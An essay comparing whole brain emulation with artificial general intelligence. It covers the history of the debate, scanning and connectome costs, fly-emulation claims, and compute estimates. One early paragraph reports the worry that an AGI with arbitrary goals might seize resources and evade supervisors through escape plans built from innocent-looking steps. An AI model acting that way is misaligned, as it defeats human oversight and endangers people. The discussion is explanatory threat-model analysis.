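# Whether human brain emulation or artificial general intelligence will come first, and what a race between them would look like

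## The two routes and why their order was thought to matter

Whole brain emulation (emulation for short) and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are two proposed routes to software that can do human intellectual work. An emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as its owner would. An AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Since the 1990s, a fairly small group of economists, computer scientists and philosophers has argued about which will arrive first and whether one order is preferable to the other.

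### Emulation, de novo AGI and neuromorphic AI

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives an early and unusually clear account of emulation. Robin Hanson, later a professor of economics at George Mason University, used the word "upload" for what newer literature calls an "emulation" and some texts call an "em". In his account, researchers first learn to identify small units of the brain, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, and to model how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They then take apart one brain, record every unit's state and connections, and run the combined model on a computer. If the models of the units are good enough, the program will respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain. If the brain belonged to a contract lawyer, a trade Hanson uses as an example, the program would draft contracts the way she did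 and remember her clients and her childhood.

For Hanson, an emulation is "good enough" if its general high-level behaviour matches the original's, even if some details do not. He also expects some attempts to get a detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotions, and produce models that would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. These damaged copies do not meet the definition, and most arguments for emulation do not apply to them. Whether even an accurate copy would feel anything is a separate dispute. Hanson answers that it must at least act as if it feels, since it acts like the original, and behaviour is what matters for the question of which technology arrives first.

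De novo AGI is AGI that engineers design or train without copying anyone's brain. An example would be a program that learns from millions of legal documents and practice cases until it drafts contracts as well as a human lawyer, and that learns medicine and bookkeeping in much the same way. It would have none of the lawyer's memories, and nobody could work out its goals from having known her.

Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual's brain. An example would be an otherwise artificial system built with the rule that determines which experiences the brain keeps, if neuroscientists discovered that rule. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online discussion notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), warns that an AI that copies only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike humans. Neuromorphic AI therefore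 belongs with de novo AGI when considering which route will come first, although the research behind it overlaps heavily with the research that emulation needs.

### Three finish lines

People who ask whether emulation or AI will come first often don't say which of two kinds of AI they mean. Goal-designed AGI is built by developers who did the extra work needed to make it pursue the goals they intend. Texts from 2000 to 2015 call this "Friendly AI". Arbitrary-goal AGI has whatever goals the building process happened to produce, because its developers did not secure them. These goals need not be malicious. For instance, developers might reward a system for profitable trades and never ask what else it would do to make a profit.

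Emulation, arbitrary-goal AGI and goal-designed AGI are three separate milestones. To build a goal-designed AGI, a group must solve the same problem as the careless builders of an arbitrary-goal AGI, and must also design its goals. So if several groups are at work and some are careless, arbitrary-goal AGI will ordinarily come before goal-designed AGI. E, A and G denote the dates of the first emulation, the first arbitrary-goal AGI and the first goal-designed AGI. Ordinarily A comes before G, so A is also the date of the first AGI of any kind.

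A comparison between emulation and goal-designed AGI therefore settles very little. Proving that emulation is the easier of the two would show that E comes before G, but not whether E comes before A. The order of E and A is what matters if the worry is about what the first AGI will do. Suppose, with invented dates, that A is 2045, E is 2060 and G is 2070. Emulation then arrives ten years before goal-designed AGI but fifteen years after the first AGI.

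The exception would be a careful group so far ahead that it finishes both jobs before any careless rival finishes one, in which case G comes before A. This is logically possible, but the group would need a lead long enough to do the extra work, and it cannot count on having one. In the meantime, emulation's real competitor is AGI built by groups that skipped the harder job.

### Why the goals were the worry

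People feared that an AGI with arbitrary goals could be dangerous even if it were merely indifferent to humans. A system that competently pursues some goal and gives human welfare no weight has reason to take resources that people need and to get around anyone who tries to stop it. Many writers added a second premise, that an AI might improve its own design and so become better at making the next improvement. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* uses the usual name, "intelligence explosion", for the hypothesised event in which an AI goes rapidly from relatively modest ability to a superhuman level. If that happened, the first such system could gain a lead that no later one would close, and its goals, whatever their origin, would decide what came after. Close supervision did not seem a sure remedy, because a plan to escape control could consist of steps that each look innocent to the supervisors.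 The intelligence explosion is a hypothesis, and the argument is a good deal weaker without it, but a careless developer's AGI could still do great harm without any sudden leap.

Some of the people who made this case in the 2000s have since taken a stronger position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), has written a book on the subject with Nate Soares. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* summarises their conclusion that nobody really knows how to make an advanced AI's actions fit human interests, so if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They accept that people can still prevent this.

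A copied human mind looked easier to understand than other forms of AI. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two main reasons. First, people have enormous experience of understanding human minds, so they may be better able to tell what an emulation is doing and to prevent behaviour they did not intend. Second, an emulation of an entire brain seems likely to have motives similar to those of the original brain, whereas with many other forms of AI it is unclear what goals the system has, or whether it has any. Because a working emulation would get most of its character from the original brain, a developer in a hurry would have less opportunity to sacrifice safety for speed.

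80,000 Hours claims that emulated minds would be better known than AI, but not that they would be safe. It cautions that human motives might not survive in an environment as alien as a computer, and that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel to begin with. The argument is about uncertainty, since emulations occupy a tiny and long-familiar region in the space of possible minds, while "whatever AI comes first" could land almost anywhere. A person can accept this and still be frightened by a fast, copyable human with unusual power.

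### How the question arose

The comparison predates the worry about goals. In *The Age of Robots*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that computer hardware would match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, and he compared three approaches to developing the software. He thought directly imitating nervous systems would be very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change that. Conventional AI had imitated some aspects of rational thought, which he estimated to be about one millionth of the problem. He thought robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest parts.

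Hanson took the approach that Moravec had found slow, emulation, and asked what would happen if it succeeded first. In a section headed "If A.I. Is Hard", he argues that if designing intelligence from scratch is among the hardest tasks people ever attempt, computers as powerful as a brain could be on sale well before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence. If neuroscientists learn to model small brain units during that interval, emulation arrives first because, as he puts it, one can port software to a new machine without understanding it.

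Hanson was mostly interested in the economics, and his argument does not involve hostile AI. He reasoned that people with loyal human-level AIs would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. Without such AIs, most wealth would remain in people's ability to work, and emulation would let factories copy that ability, so the population would grow and wages would fall. The order mattered to him because it decided whether minds of human origin would still be doing the world's work.

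A different group, which also included Hanson, brought safety into the discussion. In a book-length exchange, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated whether advanced AI would "go foom", slang for a sudden leap in power. The exchange covered emulation too, in a chapter by Hanson called "Emulations Go Foom" and two replies by Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute. The other centre of the discussion was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, where Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had written a technical roadmap for emulation. Hanson was a research associate there when he lectured on the economics of emulation to an audience interested in AI.

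By about 2009 the two institutes both preferred that emulation come before AGI. At a workshop that followed one of the Singularity Institute's public conferences, nearly everyone present, including Yudkowsky and Hanson, hoped for that order. The exceptions were people who were building AGI and were not working on the problem of its goals. Staff described the preference as a rather wistful hope and thought further analysis was liable to change it.

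In March 2010, a proposal to fund emulation as a hedge against failure to make AI safe set off a long argument online. Its central claim was that emulation is a simpler task than Friendly AI. But whether emulation comes first depends on how hard it is to build any AGI, including an unsafe one. The proposal granted that an unfriendly AI might need little more than hardware fast enough to evolve one, or that some agency might build one inadvertently. In either case, emulation could easily arrive before Friendly AI but after an unfriendly one.

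The proposal's second argument holds up better because it does not depend on which task is easier. It compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, the best scientists build an AI they believe is friendly, then give it access to the internet. The other uploads a thousand of its engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. The second world can survive more mistakes, because if a few of the thousand turn out to be sociopaths, the others can restrain them. Critics replied that power corrupts ordinary people too. They also pointed out that the thousand might not stay balanced, because emulations that altered themselves to copy faster would eventually outnumber the rest.

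Shulman (2010) developed a related worry the same year in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He argued that competition among emulations favours groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could be more likely to override human values, but they could also make it easier to solve problems that need worldwide coordination. A thousand independent minds can check one another, but a few closely knit clans that replaced them may not. Safety would then depend on institutions that the proposal took for granted.

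Other participants thought the discussion was pointless because emulation would never come first. Tim Tyler argues this forcefully in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*. He has no objection to using the brain for clues, but he cannot believe that anyone will scan a person and start up the copy before other intelligent machines exist. He points out that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning birds, and that water filters are not scanned kidneys. He expects interest in emulation to collapse once some other method works, just as few people now want aeroplanes with flapping wings. He also thinks there is little to attract funds along the way, because an emulation that does not yet work has no applications. The organisations best placed to pay for intelligent machines (he lists search engine companies, hedge fund managers and the US National Security Agency) typically want something enormous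 with superhuman abilities, not a human-sized agent. Tyler also denies that human minds are safe, given how easily they become angry and aggressive.

The funding argument seems to me-too technologies like flapping wings a fair one, and it does not need the analogy with birds.

Partial success in AI is worth paying for, unlike most partial success in emulation, and this holds whether or not one accepts the analogy with flight. Some sceptics put the chance that engineered AI would come first above 90 per cent. Their opponents accepted much of the reasoning behind that figure, including that an engineered mind may well be easier to build. But they objected to the analogy itself. One of them remarked that an abacus is easier to build than Stonehenge, which does not show which came first, because someone must understand what to build before building it.

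The argument ended without agreement, and wanting emulation to come first was not a plan for making that happen. Four questions remain. Is it easier to copy a brain than to design a mind? How near is each, given the evidence about scanning, computing and AI? How much sooner would AGI arrive if some developer did not care what goals it had? And what would follow from each order, given that a world that gets emulations first may still have to face AGI built from scratch afterwards?

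## What emulating a human brain requires, and how far the work has got

The basic steps in emulating a brain, as Hanson described, are to scan it finely enough to capture everything that matters, build a model from the scan and run it. Most work on the subject still follows the outline in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a Future of Humanity Institute roadmap written after a two-day workshop with specialists in neuroscience, computing and brain scanning. The roadmap also covers the body and surroundings that the model would need.

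### How much detail a copy needs

Deciding in advance what "everything that matters" includes is hard. A program that emulates an old games console copies the bits in its memory and what the processor does with them. It ignores the voltages in the circuits, because they affect the game only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they assume that brains have it too. There should be a level, somewhere between single atoms and the whole organ, below which a simple rule can replace the finer detail. For instance, the chemistry inside a synapse might matter only because it affects how strong the signal is. They accept that emulation would be infeasible if no such level existed, since events too small for the model to include would keep changing what the brain does.

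The table shows six of the roadmap's eleven candidate levels, with the memory and processing power that emulating one human brain at normal speed would require. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is the number of elementary calculations a computer does each second.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
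| 4 | Every neuron's firing and every connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Even within the consensus range, going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the memory needed by 125 and the processing by ten million.

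Sandberg and Bostrom give these numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and at least one is miscalculated. At level 4 they assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 time steps a second, which gives 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times the figure they print. The error changes none of their conclusions, and 10¹⁹ happens to be close to a recent estimate from a more detailed model.

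The roadmap distinguishes a generic emulation, which would behave and learn as humans do, from an individual one, which would also keep most of a particular person's memories and skills, such as the contract lawyer's knowledge of clients. John Fiala, who introduced the scheme of levels at the workshop, thought that level 4 was the coarsest that could capture one person's brain, and that capturing it fully probably needed level 6 or finer.

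Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They keep the roadmap's rule that an emulation must produce its behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary fails this test, however well it imitates the style. If a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would recall the event or say that it couldn't. The report also adds the recording of living brains at work to the roadmap's list of basic capabilities, because a map of a dead brain doesn't settle how its neurons behave. It estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

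### Preserving and scanning the brain

The methods that can resolve single synapses across a large volume all work on dead tissue, so the original brain does not survive the scan. Technicians fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope then photographs every slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the 2007 workshop concluded that a scan should resolve 5 nanometres within a slice and 50 nanometres from one slice to the next. Electron microscopes can achieve this resolution, but a human brain is very large to scan this way.

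The most detailed recent costing is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a memo on the online forum LessWrong. The author took most of the facts from the 2025 report and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the back-of-the-envelope estimates. According to a note at the top, the ideas are the author's own, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, which hold the detailed calculations. The arithmetic therefore needs checking, and some of it does not add up.

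By the memo's figures, twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Nobody has done the mouse scan, although the memo describes it in the past tense, and the four years are calculated from the microscopes' speed. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, as Zanichelli and colleagues report.

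Expansion microscopy may be a cheaper way to image a brain. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to between 16 and 24 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can make out smaller features. The most advanced version imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that pace a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, longer than electron microscopy would need. But other light microscopes already collect data 56 times faster, which would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years and perhaps $4 billion. These faster microscopes do not yet resolve enough detail to trace neurons, so the $4 billion estimate assumes that someone will combine their speed with the better tissue preparation.

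Expansion microscopy can also identify particular proteins, which may matter more than its price advantage. An electron microscope shows shapes but very little chemistry, so two synapses with different receptor proteins can look identical. In expanded tissue, technicians can label proteins with fluorescent antibodies, four to six kinds in each round and up to about 20 with repeated staining. Each extra round takes more time and money.

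To finish in a single year, the project would need all 16,000 microscopes at once and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue. The chemical preparation would still take several weeks, however much money was spent. djbinder also rightly stresses the risk that a team could scan a person's brain and then discover that it had failed to stain a protein that mattered, when the brain was already gone. Any sensible project would therefore complete at least one mouse brain first, and probably several.

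A scanner that left the brain alive would avoid all this, but no one is close to building one. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, which is thousands of times too coarse. Two-photon microscopy resolves about one micrometre but reaches only a millimetre deep. X-ray methods can image fixed tissue without slicing it, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but so far only in samples tens of micrometres wide. At their present speed, imaging a human brain would take millions of years.

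### Turning images into a connectome

A scan of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce at least 10²¹ bytes of images. If each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses takes about 100 bits to describe, the connectome extracted from those images would take up only about two petabytes (2 × 10¹⁵ bytes), or one byte for every 500,000 bytes of images.

Extracting the wiring diagram means following each nerve fibre through thousands of brain slices. Neural networks trace the fibres first, and people then look for mistakes, such as two neurons merged into one or a fibre cut off halfway. In one sample of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, reviewing the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours.

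Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Biologists published the first, of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and have since mapped about ten individual worms. In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire finished mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of the fly's entire nervous system and its connections with the rest of the body. Several laboratories have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to trace the wiring, and are still correcting the tracing.

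Mapping a mammal's brain is much further off. The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but it is only 0.2 per cent of the brain, and proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of the cells in the sample. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Reviewers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

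The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen much faster than the maps have grown. Zanichelli and colleagues put the original worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and recent zebrafish work at about $100. The projected cost of a mouse connectome has dropped even more sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete one would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading, and could take 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Maximilian Schons accompanying the 2025 report, gives a newer estimate of about $100 million and five years.

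Schons credits the change to three advances. Expansion microscopy makes the images cheaper to collect. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, developed protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour, so that software can match the two ends of a broken fibre. Google Research built PATHFINDER, an AI tool that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so the new estimate of $100 million comes to roughly $1.40 per neuron. The old estimate comes to $100 to $300 per neuron, about what zebrafish researchers pay today. The fall "from billions to $100 million" is therefore a forecast that costs will drop about seventyfold from the lowest anyone has achieved, and in an animal whose neurons are larger and more complex than a fish larva's. At PATHFINDER's speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, a mouse brain would take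 about 7.4 million hours. If these are computing hours at $2 each, they would cost about $15 million, well within the estimate, but if a person has to supervise the machine throughout, wages alone would exceed $100 million.

The same calculation for a human brain gives $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and about $120 billion at $1.40. djbinder's $4 billion is much lower because it covers only the scan, on the expectation that AI will make tracing almost free. The computing for tracing is indeed cheap. One of the memo's appendices estimates that it would take a single H100, Nvidia's widely used AI chip, 30 to 300 years. The upper end should be about 3,000 years, because the two tracing methods it compares differ a hundredfold in the computing they need, but even that would cost only about $55 million in chip rental. Nearly all of the expense in the larger totals comes from people correcting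 the software's mistakes, so the price of a human connectome depends mostly on how many mistakes the software makes.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons touch and at how many points. It does not show how strong the signal is at each point, how learning changes it, or what happens when the brain releases a chemical that alters how a whole circuit works. To simulate a brain from a connectome, researchers also need a functional model, which gives the rules for how neurons respond to input and how their connections change.

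The best-known attempt to emulate a whole brain is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues in Kristin Scott's laboratory at Berkeley. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?", 2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how little of the model comes from measurement. Each model neuron adds up the current it receives, slowly leaks some away, fires when the total reaches a threshold and then resets. The model uses the number of synapses between two cells as the strength of their connection. A separate program predicts from images of the brain whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Thresholds, time constants and membrane resistance are the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

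This crude model works surprisingly well for some reflexes. When Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through several layers of cells and reached MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. A real fly extends its proboscis when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted which cells along the way should trigger the same movement without any sugar. When the researchers activated those cells with light in living flies, some of the predictions held and others failed. The wiring evidently carries a good deal of the information behind a simple reflex, but these tests don't show how much it carries about behaviour that depends on hunger, mood or memory.

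To do better, modellers need recordings from living brains to set the unknown values and check the result. The most complete recordings so far cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. The usual technique, which makes active cells glow, samples only 1 to 30 times a second, too slowly to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, roughly one per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future.

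They therefore propose that researchers first measure everything in small animals, structure and activity together, and learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins. Researchers would then scan a mammal's brain and apply those predictions to it. The plan is reasonable, but nobody knows whether what holds for a worm or a fish will also hold for a human cortex.

The worm's wiring is known, but that is not enough to emulate its nervous system. The same diagram is compatible with many different nervous systems, depending on the strength and sign of each connection and on the signalling chemicals around it. Recordings of neural activity could narrow the possibilities, but they cover only half the cells and rarely come from the same individual as the map. Passive recordings also often fail to reveal which neurons drive which. Computing power is not the obstacle,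 since Sandberg and Bostrom judged as early as 2008 that modest computer clusters could simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies.

BAAIWorm, which djbinder calls the most advanced simulation of a whole organism, reproduces the worm's basic movements. But its connections never change, it cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm. Some researchers now want to stimulate neurons one at a time and measure how all the others respond, which would replace much of the guesswork. Nobody has yet done that experiment in full, nearly forty years after the first map of the worm's nervous system.

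### Why learning is harder than firing

A neuron operates on several timescales. It responds to signals within milliseconds. Its synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken over fractions of a second, and more lasting changes in strength take minutes or hours. Over days and weeks, the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones.

Scientists understand the brain's fast electrical signalling well. They have tested the equations for it for decades, and simple neuron models reproduce the firing they record. The main open question is whether a neuron can be modelled as a single point or needs several compartments, which would take about a hundred times as much computation. For the brain's slower processes, scientists have rules that fit particular laboratory procedures, but they do not know whether those rules hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life.

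Part of the difficulty is measuring how synapses change. A researcher would want to examine a synapse, let the brain keep working for a few hours and then examine it again, but the methods with enough detail destroy the tissue, so each synapse can be examined only once. djbinder suggests growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them in many different ways and preserving each batch at a different moment. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, and each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and no one knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. Scientists worked out the classic timing rule for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, but nobody has tried to establish the full rules for even one type of neuron.

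The alternative is to simulate the chemistry molecule by molecule. A single such experiment would cost $20,000 to $2 million with present algorithms, djbinder estimates, though the cost could fall a lot if someone found good shortcuts.

Most models, including the ones in the 2025 report's estimates of computing needs, leave out long-term learning. djbinder expects an emulation without it to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Such an emulation of the contract lawyer might recognise a clause she had drafted years ago, but could not remember a client's instructions from that morning.

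Roughly correct learning rules would not be enough either. Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences all affect how people learn and feel, whereas patients who lose much of their brain tissue can often still think and speak. djbinder infers that fast signalling tolerates errors but slow change does not, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules would drift away from the original person, somewhat as if it had been on a drug for years. Many drugs also alter the fast signals, so the contrast is less clear than this suggests. The conclusion still matters to anyone who wants emulations for their familiar human motives, because this drift could change those motives.

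### Connecting a brain model to a body

Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect the body to cause much trouble. They estimated that a complete simulation of the human body would need around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a convincing world for all the senses several times that, both far less than the brain itself would need. They thought a merely adequate body and an environment like a video game would be enough for early tests, but warned that a new emulation might need time to get used to its body. Recent work on flies suggests that they were right about the computing power, but that connecting the brain to the body is harder than those figures imply.

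In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced for the company that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the graph of connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections, a record of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for firing. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted the fly with earlier projects that used far smaller nervous systems or relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

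Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It does not repeat the 91 per cent, and it describes the project as joining existing models together. The brain is Shiu's 2024 model (he is now Eon's head of engineering). The body is NeuroMechFly, an 87-joint model that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals between the two. When the virtual fly's legs touch sugar, the program activates the brain model's taste neurons. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns that activity into instructions to go forward, turn, groom or feed.

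But separate controllers move the legs, not the brain model. Eon's team used controllers that machine learning had already trained to imitate the way flies walk. The engineers compare the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, from which an observer can tell where the car is going without knowing how the engine works. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon uses only a few, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each should affect the movement. They admit that the visual system is currently somewhat "decorative", because what the simulated fly sees has little influence on what it does. The simulation also largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

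Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues showed why this matters. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they attached a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, although a worm has no legs and its brain contains nothing about using them. Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that a brain model is correct, because the trained network can produce it even when the model is wrong. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that anyone who cites such behavior as evidence should also test whether a randomly wired brain would do just as well.

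Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought that a random network might well produce a walking fly in Eon's set-up, and he pointed out that the company had not published enough detail for anyone to tell. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon's own account describes imitation learning, but the objection applies to both. Shiu largely conceded the point. He agreed that the result is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

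The criticism invalidates the walking part of the demonstration. The links from sugar to feeding and from dust to grooming have better support, because they come from the earlier model, whose predictions researchers had tested in living flies. Eon has shown that a real wiring diagram can select among a few ready-made movements in response to a few stimuli, which is interesting but far from an upload.

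After the release of a new connectome of the male fly, hobbyists posted videos that appeared to show fly brains playing the games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that flies have not been uploaded and that most of these demonstrations lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had learned one song and could not play another.

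### What a human emulation would cost to run

The closest thing so far to a running model of a human brain is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of normal speed. According to Asimov Press, the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation shows that computers can handle that many simplified neurons, but it does not reproduce any particular person's brain.

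djbinder estimates what a more realistic model would take, using a reference case from the 2025 report that divides each neuron into five compartments. The program updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each update of a synapse takes about 8 operations, so one synapse needs 80,000 operations a second, and 170 trillion of them need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The neurons themselves add only about 2 per cent. An H100 manages 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work, which gives about 209,000 chips. (Its advertised speed is much higher, but only for the dense matrix arithmetic of AI models.) The chips would also have to fetch every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, and this pushes the total to somewhere between 400,000 and a million.

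Almost all of that effort is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second and most updates change nothing. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how its state has changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per signal. If neurons fire once a second on average, the work on synapses falls about 800-fold.

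The saving on the whole simulation is much smaller. The neurons still need updating at every step, and chips are inefficient at accessing scattered locations in memory. Thousands of chips must also keep exchanging messages, at a scale that no published benchmark covers. djbinder estimates an overall gain of 10 to 50 times. The central estimate is about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, including the savings from less precise arithmetic and the extra work of simulating learning. About 5,000 H100s could supply that.

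They could not hold the brain in memory, however, because the state of every synapse has to be stored even when the synapse is inactive, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise found that memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, now limit large simulations. Even a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes by their estimate, several times what the largest single chip can hold, although one such chip could do the calculations.

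The memo's main text puts this memory at 3 to 5 petabytes and says that holding it would require 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the central figure. But dividing 3 to 5 petabytes by 80 gigabytes gives 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which overlaps only the top of that range. The gap arises because the appendix's lower figures assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses to save memory, a step called pruning. The main text mentions pruning only as something that might reduce the number further. The next table compares the appendix's three cases with the simple division, using the memo's rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

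| Case in the appendix | Memory (petabytes) | Chips in the memo | Chips by division | Cost per hour by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 | 40,000 | 43,750 | $87,500 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 | 20,000 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 | 10,000 | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The differences within each row come from rounding and matter far less than the assumption about pruning. The memo's headline cost of about $40,000 an hour depends on pruning, which nobody has validated for realistic brain models, according to the appendix. Pruning could easily do harm, since a weak synapse may be the trace of something the person half remembers. Without it, the memo's own method gives about $80,000 to $90,000 an hour. If the values that track learning also need full precision, the appendix raises the memory to 4.5 petabytes, which would take about 56,000 chips and cost more than $110,000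 an hour.

Spending more on chips speeds up the simulation only up to a point. The simulation moves forward in steps of 100 microseconds, which is also how long the chips have to compute each step at normal speed. Every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, each simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds just to update them. At five times normal speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, it lasts 10 microseconds, less than the calculation alone requires. djbinder therefore puts the practical limit at about five times normal speed. With more chips, each would have fewer neurons to update, so the simulation could run somewhat faster, at a higher price. But at a hundred times normal speed, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network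 and return, and adding chips would not help.

These limits apply to today's hardware and to one model of the neuron. A simpler model that still behaved like the person would need far less computing power, while level 6 of the 2008 roadmap would need about a million times more than the memo's starting point. By the memo's central estimates, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026, about 40 million H100-equivalents, could run some 2,000 emulations. An hour of an emulated person's thinking would cost $40,000 at normal speed and $8,000 at the fastest speed, while a senior professional charges about $200 an hour.

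## Whether copying a mind is easier than designing one

People who expect emulation to come first argue that designing a mind requires an understanding of intelligence that nobody has, while copying one requires little understanding but a great deal of work. They know that nobody has yet emulated even a worm and that a human emulation would be enormously expensive.

### The software-porting argument

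Hanson most likes to compare AI research to rewriting an old program for a new computer, and brain emulation to running the original program through an emulator. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, he explains that a programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one based on that guess. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. The emulator works even if nobody alive knows how the program works.

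His argument can be laid out like this:

- Premise 1: If a computer model reproduces how each small part of a brain responds to the others, and which parts connect to which, the whole model will behave like the brain, whether or not anyone understands why.
- Premise 2: Such a model needs cheap computers, brain scans with enough detail and a model of each type of brain cell. All three will probably be good enough within roughly a century.
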